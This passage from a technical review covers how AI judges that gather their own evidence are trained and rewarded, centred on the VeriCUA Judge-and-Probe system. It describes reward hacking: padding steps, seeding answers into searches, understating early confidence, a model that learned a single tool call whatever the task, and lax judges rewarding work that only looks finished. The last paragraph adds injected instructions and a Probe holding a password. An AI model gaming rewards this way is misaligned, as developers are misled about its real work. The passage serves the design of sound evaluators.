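Results depend heavily on how a method uses the signal. Zou and colleagues compared two ways of using the same marks on the film task, AREW and adding the marks directly to the reward. With accurate marks, AREW scored 80.3% and the direct reward 73.7%. They then turned 30% of the negative marks positive, so that some bad steps looked good. Tokens with positive marks outnumbered those with negative marks by 5.9 to 1 under the direct reward, compared with 1.6 to 1 under AREW. The direct reward's score fell to 23.3% and AREW's to 30.7%.

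A direct reward increases with every additional step marked +1. AREW's changes cancel out within each trajectory, and it changes nothing if all the steps are marked positive, so a model gains less by adding steps that only look good. GCA limits the damage differently, because a wrongly classified attempt changes a token's advantage by at most 10%.

Some signals are also easier to produce without doing useful work. A model that already suspects an answer can put it in the search query, and the search engine will tend to return pages that contain it. The text match would then count this as finding evidence, whether or not the pages support the answer. Similarly, a judge rewarded for new facts could collect trivial ones, and one rewarded for rising confidence could understate its confidence at the start. The papers don't report these tricks, but the rewards would allow them.

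Retrieving a specific annotated passage is harder to fake, but rewarding it doesn't discourage a judge from retrieving everything else too, unless each search carries a penalty or the judge can make only a few.

A developer can test a proxy before relying on it. Zhang recommends comparing proxies with real interventions on a sample of cases. For a judge with a fixed document collection, this means returning to the point before a search, replacing the search with another action and running the judge to a verdict several times. If searches that the proxy scores positively don't lead to correct verdicts more often than their replacements, the proxy is rewarding something other than a search's contribution to a correct verdict.

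## How are judges that gather their own evidence trained?

A judge that inspects a live computer usually cannot return to an earlier state and try a different check. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge under this limit to decide whether a computer-use agent, a model that operates programs through the screen, has finished its task. The agent's screenshots are often not enough to tell, because they may not show the contents of a saved file or a setting in a closed menu.

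### A Judge and a Probe

VeriCUA divides the work between two models, a Judge and a Probe. The Judge reads the task, the agent's list of actions and its latest screenshots. It then writes three to five checks, such as whether a slide's title has the right wording, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if every check is satisfied and failure if any check is violated. Otherwise the Judge returns "uncertain" and passes the unresolved checks to the Probe.

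The Probe operates the computer to look for evidence, under instructions not to change anything. It gets at most two rounds of 15 steps each. After each round, it returns an updated status for the checks, with supporting screenshots, and the Judge decides whether to stop. Training updates only the Judge and keeps the Probe frozen.

The Judge therefore controls what to check and when to stop. In one example, the task required notes on every slide of a presentation. When GPT-5.4 acted as the Judge, it requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained Judge had the Probe look for a slide with missing notes. The Probe found one, and the Judge stopped because one such slide is enough to show that the task failed, though confirming success would still have required checking every slide.

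Earlier systems left these choices to prompted models. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a general-purpose model to plan the checks and other agents to carry them out. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a single agent for both jobs. Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot tell from the task alone which checks will work. That depends on where the evidence is, what state the agent left and what the Probe can reach, so the Judge has to learn by carrying out checks and comparing its verdicts with the true outcomes.

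### Why each final state allows only one attempt

GRPO needs several rollouts on the same problem. A computer-use agent can provide them because it starts from a saved state that the developer can reload. But the judge starts wherever the agent finished, and replaying the agent's actions may not lead to the same state. Two computers with identical screenshots can also differ in ways that matter, such as unsaved edits. The judge's first inspection also changes the computer, so a second rollout on it would start from a different state.

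Without a second attempt, a developer cannot tell whether a judge that probed and gave the right verdict could have done so from the screenshots alone. Saving and restoring the complete state of a virtual machine might avoid this problem, but VeriCUA does not depend on doing so.

Wang and colleagues instead build the cost of probing into the reward:

| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
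| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Deciding without probing increases both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. The higher reward encourages the Judge to use the evidence it already has, and the larger penalty discourages hasty decisions. Attempts that end without a usable verdict receive the lowest reward, so the Judge cannot avoid a penalty by remaining uncertain. The number of probing steps does not affect the reward, because the frozen Probe determines how long a check takes.

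Training then calculates advantages much as GRPO does, except that the mean and standard deviation come from a batch of attempts at different final states. For example, if a batch contains one correct and one wrong verdict without probing, and one of each with probing, the mean reward is 0.175 and the standard deviation is about 0.70. The correct verdicts get advantages of +1.18 without probing and +0.75 with it, and the wrong verdicts get −1.25 without probing and −0.68 with it.

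This comparison is noisier than GRPO's because it doesn't account for how hard each case is. A correct verdict on an obvious failure gets the same credit as one on a case that would fool most judges. The differences average out over many batches, but each update is less reliable.

Before reinforcement learning, the Judge learned to imitate about 1,270 verification records from a larger model, Kimi K2.6. The team kept only records whose verdict matched the true outcome. They then trained the Judge with reinforcement learning on agents' attempts at 280 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work.

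### Results on three kinds of device

The tests measured agreement, the share of verdicts that match those of a program with access to the true outcome. The team never trained the Judge on MobileWorld's phone tasks or WebArena-Verified's web tasks.

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 81.40% | 66.25% | 58.50% | 68.72% |
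| Kimi K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| 4 billion parameters, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| 4 billion parameters, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |
| 1 billion parameters, prompted | 52.29% | 58.75% | 40.50% | 50.51% |
| 1 billion parameters, trained | 77.11% | 75.50% | 62.25% | 71.62% |

Prompted judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all averaged between 68% and 70%, and examples in the prompt made little difference. The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge reached 74.08% and used 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples. That count excludes the Judge's own tokens. Including them would probably widen the difference in cost, since the trained Judge is a small model.

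Model size mattered more on the desktop tasks than the averages suggest. On those tasks, prompted GPT-5.4 beat the prompted 4-billion-parameter model by eight points, and training only brought the smaller model level with GPT-5.4. The trained Judge's average lead over GPT-5.4 comes from the phone and web tasks.

Training on desktop tasks also improved the 4-billion-parameter Judge by 4 points on phone tasks, but by only 1.25 points on web tasks, or five of 400 verdicts. It was still wrong on more than a third of web tasks.

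The test cases were also unusually stable. The team replayed each agent's actions to give every judge a fresh computer, and kept only trajectories that had the same outcome in six replays. This excludes the states that are hardest to reproduce, and those states are the main reason for training on single attempts.

Wang and colleagues then used the verdicts as rewards to train a computer-use agent by GRPO. The share of 280 desktop tasks that the agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.93% to 47.14%, a gain of nine tasks, compared with five using verdicts from the prompted Judge. On the 74 tasks that involve several applications, none of which the agent had trained on, the number solved rose from 13 to 17, compared with 15 using the prompted Judge. Better verdicts seem to have helped, but differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

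### Did the checks improve, or the stopping?

No experiment in the paper changes one of the Judge's two choices while holding the other fixed. Several results bear on the question indirectly.

The clearest evidence about checks comes from 33 desktop cases where the screenshots lacked the decisive evidence but the Probe could reach it. With the same Probe, the trained Judge's checks led to relevant evidence in 61.9% of Probe actions, compared with 47.6% for GPT-5.4's. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2% to 5.5%. In one case, the agent had to disable a feature called Presenter Console. The trained Judge's check included the setting's location, and the Probe confirmed the setting in two steps. When a check named only the feature, the Probe searched for nine steps without success.

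On the OSWorld tasks, imitating successful records raised agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, about two-thirds of the total improvement, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.00%. Reinforcement learning helped mainly on cases where the Judge used the Probe. This suggests that the Judge learned to run better checks or to interpret the results better, although a change in which cases it chose to probe could have the same effect.

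When the team stopped the trained Judge from using the Probe, agreement fell to 74.09%, and the first round of probing accounted for most of the difference. Part of the drop may come from cases the Judge left undecided, because an "uncertain" verdict never counts as agreement.

Replacing the 35-billion-parameter Probe with 9-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions left agreement between 82.00% and 82.73%, so the Probe's size was not the limiting factor, at least within one family of models.

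A developer could separate the two choices by sending the trained Judge's checks to the Probe and letting the untrained Judge decide when to stop, then swapping the two Judges' roles.

### What freezing the Probe separates

All the VeriCUA Judges use the same Probe on a given benchmark, so differences in their performance can't be due to the Probe. But a frozen Probe can still make mistakes in a single attempt. If the Judge's check targets the right setting but the Probe fails to find it, training still penalizes the check.

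Every token the Judge writes during an attempt gets the same advantage, so its different skills also share one reward. Suppose the Judge asks for a slide without notes, the Probe returns a screenshot of one, and the Judge misreads it and declares success. The attempt earns −0.3, so training discourages the good request along with the misreading. Methods that divide credit among a search agent's steps would score the request separately, for instance by whether it led to the decisive slide.

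VeriCUA reduces how much the Judge has to interpret. The Probe proposes a status for each check, and the Judge's prompt requires it to accept that status unless the screenshots clearly contradict it. The frozen Probe therefore does some of the interpretation, and training cannot improve that part. The Judge also has to keep the checks it wrote at the start. It can update their status but cannot add a new check in response to a surprising finding.

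### Could the bonus encourage guessing?

The reward schedule implies a level of confidence at which the Judge should stop looking. Let p be its chance of being right from the screenshots and q its chance of being right after probing, and assume that it always reaches a verdict. The expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without probing and q − 0.3 with it. Probing therefore pays only if

$$q > 1.7p - 0.4$$

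| Chance of being right without probing | Accuracy that makes probing worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | above 45% |
| 60% | above 62% |
| 70% | above 79% |
| 80% | above 96% |
| 83% or more | impossible |

The schedule discourages blind guessing. When the Judge has an even chance of being right, probing has a higher expected reward than an immediate verdict, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. But the schedule encourages the Judge to accept a moderate risk of error. Once the Judge is right about 82% of the time on a certain kind of case, an immediate verdict has the higher expected reward, even if the Probe could settle every such case. Increasing the reward for a correct verdict after probing from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise this threshold to about 94%.

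The team logged how the Judge behaved while its verdicts were training the agent:

| | Prompted Judge | Trained Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the Probe | 5.70% | 4.28% |
| Agreement with the true outcome | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| False-negative rate (successes judged as failures) | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Verdict unresolved | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The trained Judge probed less often and was right more often, so the bonus did not make it a worse judge overall. But the paper does not report false positives, where the Judge approves a failed attempt. A Judge that accepts convincing screenshots too readily would make this error.

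The published figures imply a minimum rate of false approvals, where the Judge approves a failure. The trained Judge disagreed with the true outcome in 18.6% of cases. False negatives can account for at most 4.6 percentage points of this and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so at least 13.6% of all its verdicts were false approvals. The same calculation puts the prompted Judge's rate between 10.3% and 20.3%, so training could have made false approvals either more or less common. They were the trained Judge's most frequent error, and an agent that learns from its verdicts could learn to produce work that only looks finished.

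A training run without the bonus would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues report none. Even without such a bonus, a model may check too little. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Bai, Cai and colleagues describe a model that answered questions about images and learned to make a single tool call whatever the task required. They added a reward for keeping the number of calls close to an expert's estimate.

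### What other trained judges are rewarded for

A judge that works on saved text or images can attempt the same case several times from the same material, so its developers can compare the attempts. Three teams have trained judges with tools in this way. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks mathematical solutions using Python. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TIR-Judge, which can run code while it compares responses. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge for questions about images and long documents. This judge can zoom in, retrieve pages and run checks on a response's text.

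| Judge | Reward for a correct verdict | Reward for a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| VeriCUA | More if it did not probe | Smaller penalty if it probed |
| AgentV-RL | +1 | −1 |
| TIR-Judge | 1 if the format and any code are also in order, otherwise 0.1 | 0 |
| ARM-Thinker, final stage | Extra credit if a tool call succeeded | Some credit for trying a tool |

AgentV-RL has the simplest reward. Its judge checks each solution forwards from the problem and backwards from the answer. The judge picked a correct solution 79.0% of the time when choosing among 128 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 72.4% for the untrained starting model. It reached 77.4% without Python, so the tool added only 1.6 points. The abstract reports a lead of 25.2 points over an outcome reward model, but the starting model already had 18.6 of those points before training.

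TIR-Judge's reward discourages careless tool use. A correct verdict earns the full reward only if the judge makes at most three tool calls and its code runs without errors. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, where code seldom helps, the judge must not call the tool. In one case, the judge had to compare two letters that were supposed to be all in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. An untrained model counted 23 and 20 by reading and chose the wrong letter. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60 and showed that the second letter was not all in capitals.

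Giving the same tool to an untrained 8-billion-parameter model barely helped. On a test with objectively checkable answers, the model chose the better response 65.5% of the time without code and 65.7% with it. TIR-Judge, trained from the same model, reached 75.7%. A judge that Xu and colleagues trained on the same data without code did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly better on chat and safety.

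In contrast to VeriCUA's reward, ARM-Thinker's encourages tool use. An early stage of training gives credit for any attempt to use a tool, and the final stage adds a bonus when a correct verdict follows a successful call. On the team's own benchmark for judges, the 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 46.1% without tools and 44.3% with them. After training, it scored 59.2% without tools and 64.6% with them. Most of the improvement was therefore in judging itself, but the model also learned to benefit from its tools.

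Ding and colleagues compared three rewards. When rewarded only for accuracy and format, the judge made about 0.7 tool calls per case and reached 77.5% accuracy. Adding a fixed bonus for calling a tool raised these to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. Their own reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. They conclude that a fixed bonus causes overuse, but it led to only slightly more calls than their own reward. Their formula also doesn't measure whether a successful call contributed to the verdict, so an unnecessary call that works still earns a bonus.

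### Uneven gains and added costs

In November 2026, You and colleagues collected scores for five agentic judges, which carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict, and three judges that only reason in text. They filled gaps in the published results by running the released code.

| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| Best of the other four agentic judges | 87.6% | 66.9% | 51.9% |
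| Weakest agentic judge | 52.0% | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| Best text-only judge | 86.0% | 73.9% | 67.7% |

They find that agentic judges do not always outperform text-only ones. On RM-Bench, only TIR-Judge beat the text-only judges, and on JudgeBench the best text-only judge scored slightly higher than TIR-Judge. The JudgeBench result is doubtful because Xu and colleagues report 72.0% there for the version of TIR-Judge whose other two scores match the survey's. That score would put TIR-Judge first on all three tests, though the other four agentic judges would still trail on two of them.

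These benchmarks use fixed pairs of responses, so they are a poor test of a judge's ability to find missing evidence. You et al. point out that the scores do not separate the effects of planning, tool use, gathering evidence and deciding when to stop. A high score also may not predict whether training another model on the judge's verdicts will improve that model.

Extra checks take time and money, and the delays add up when each check depends on the previous result. This is a particular problem when verdicts serve as training rewards, because the judge must then examine every rollout. AgentV-RL's judge used 8,349 tokens per solution, compared with 2,560 for its starting model, and took 323 seconds instead of 119. Training can reduce this overhead. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge partly on its own correct attempts, favouring those with the shortest text or fewest tool calls, and report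 that code execution added no time overall.

According to You and colleagues, a judge with access to live systems may read a page that contains instructions meant to mislead it, or may alter the system it is inspecting. VeriCUA's desktop Probe has full use of the mouse and keyboard, and its prompt includes the computer's password. Its protection against altering the agent's work is a written instruction not to save, delete or edit anything.
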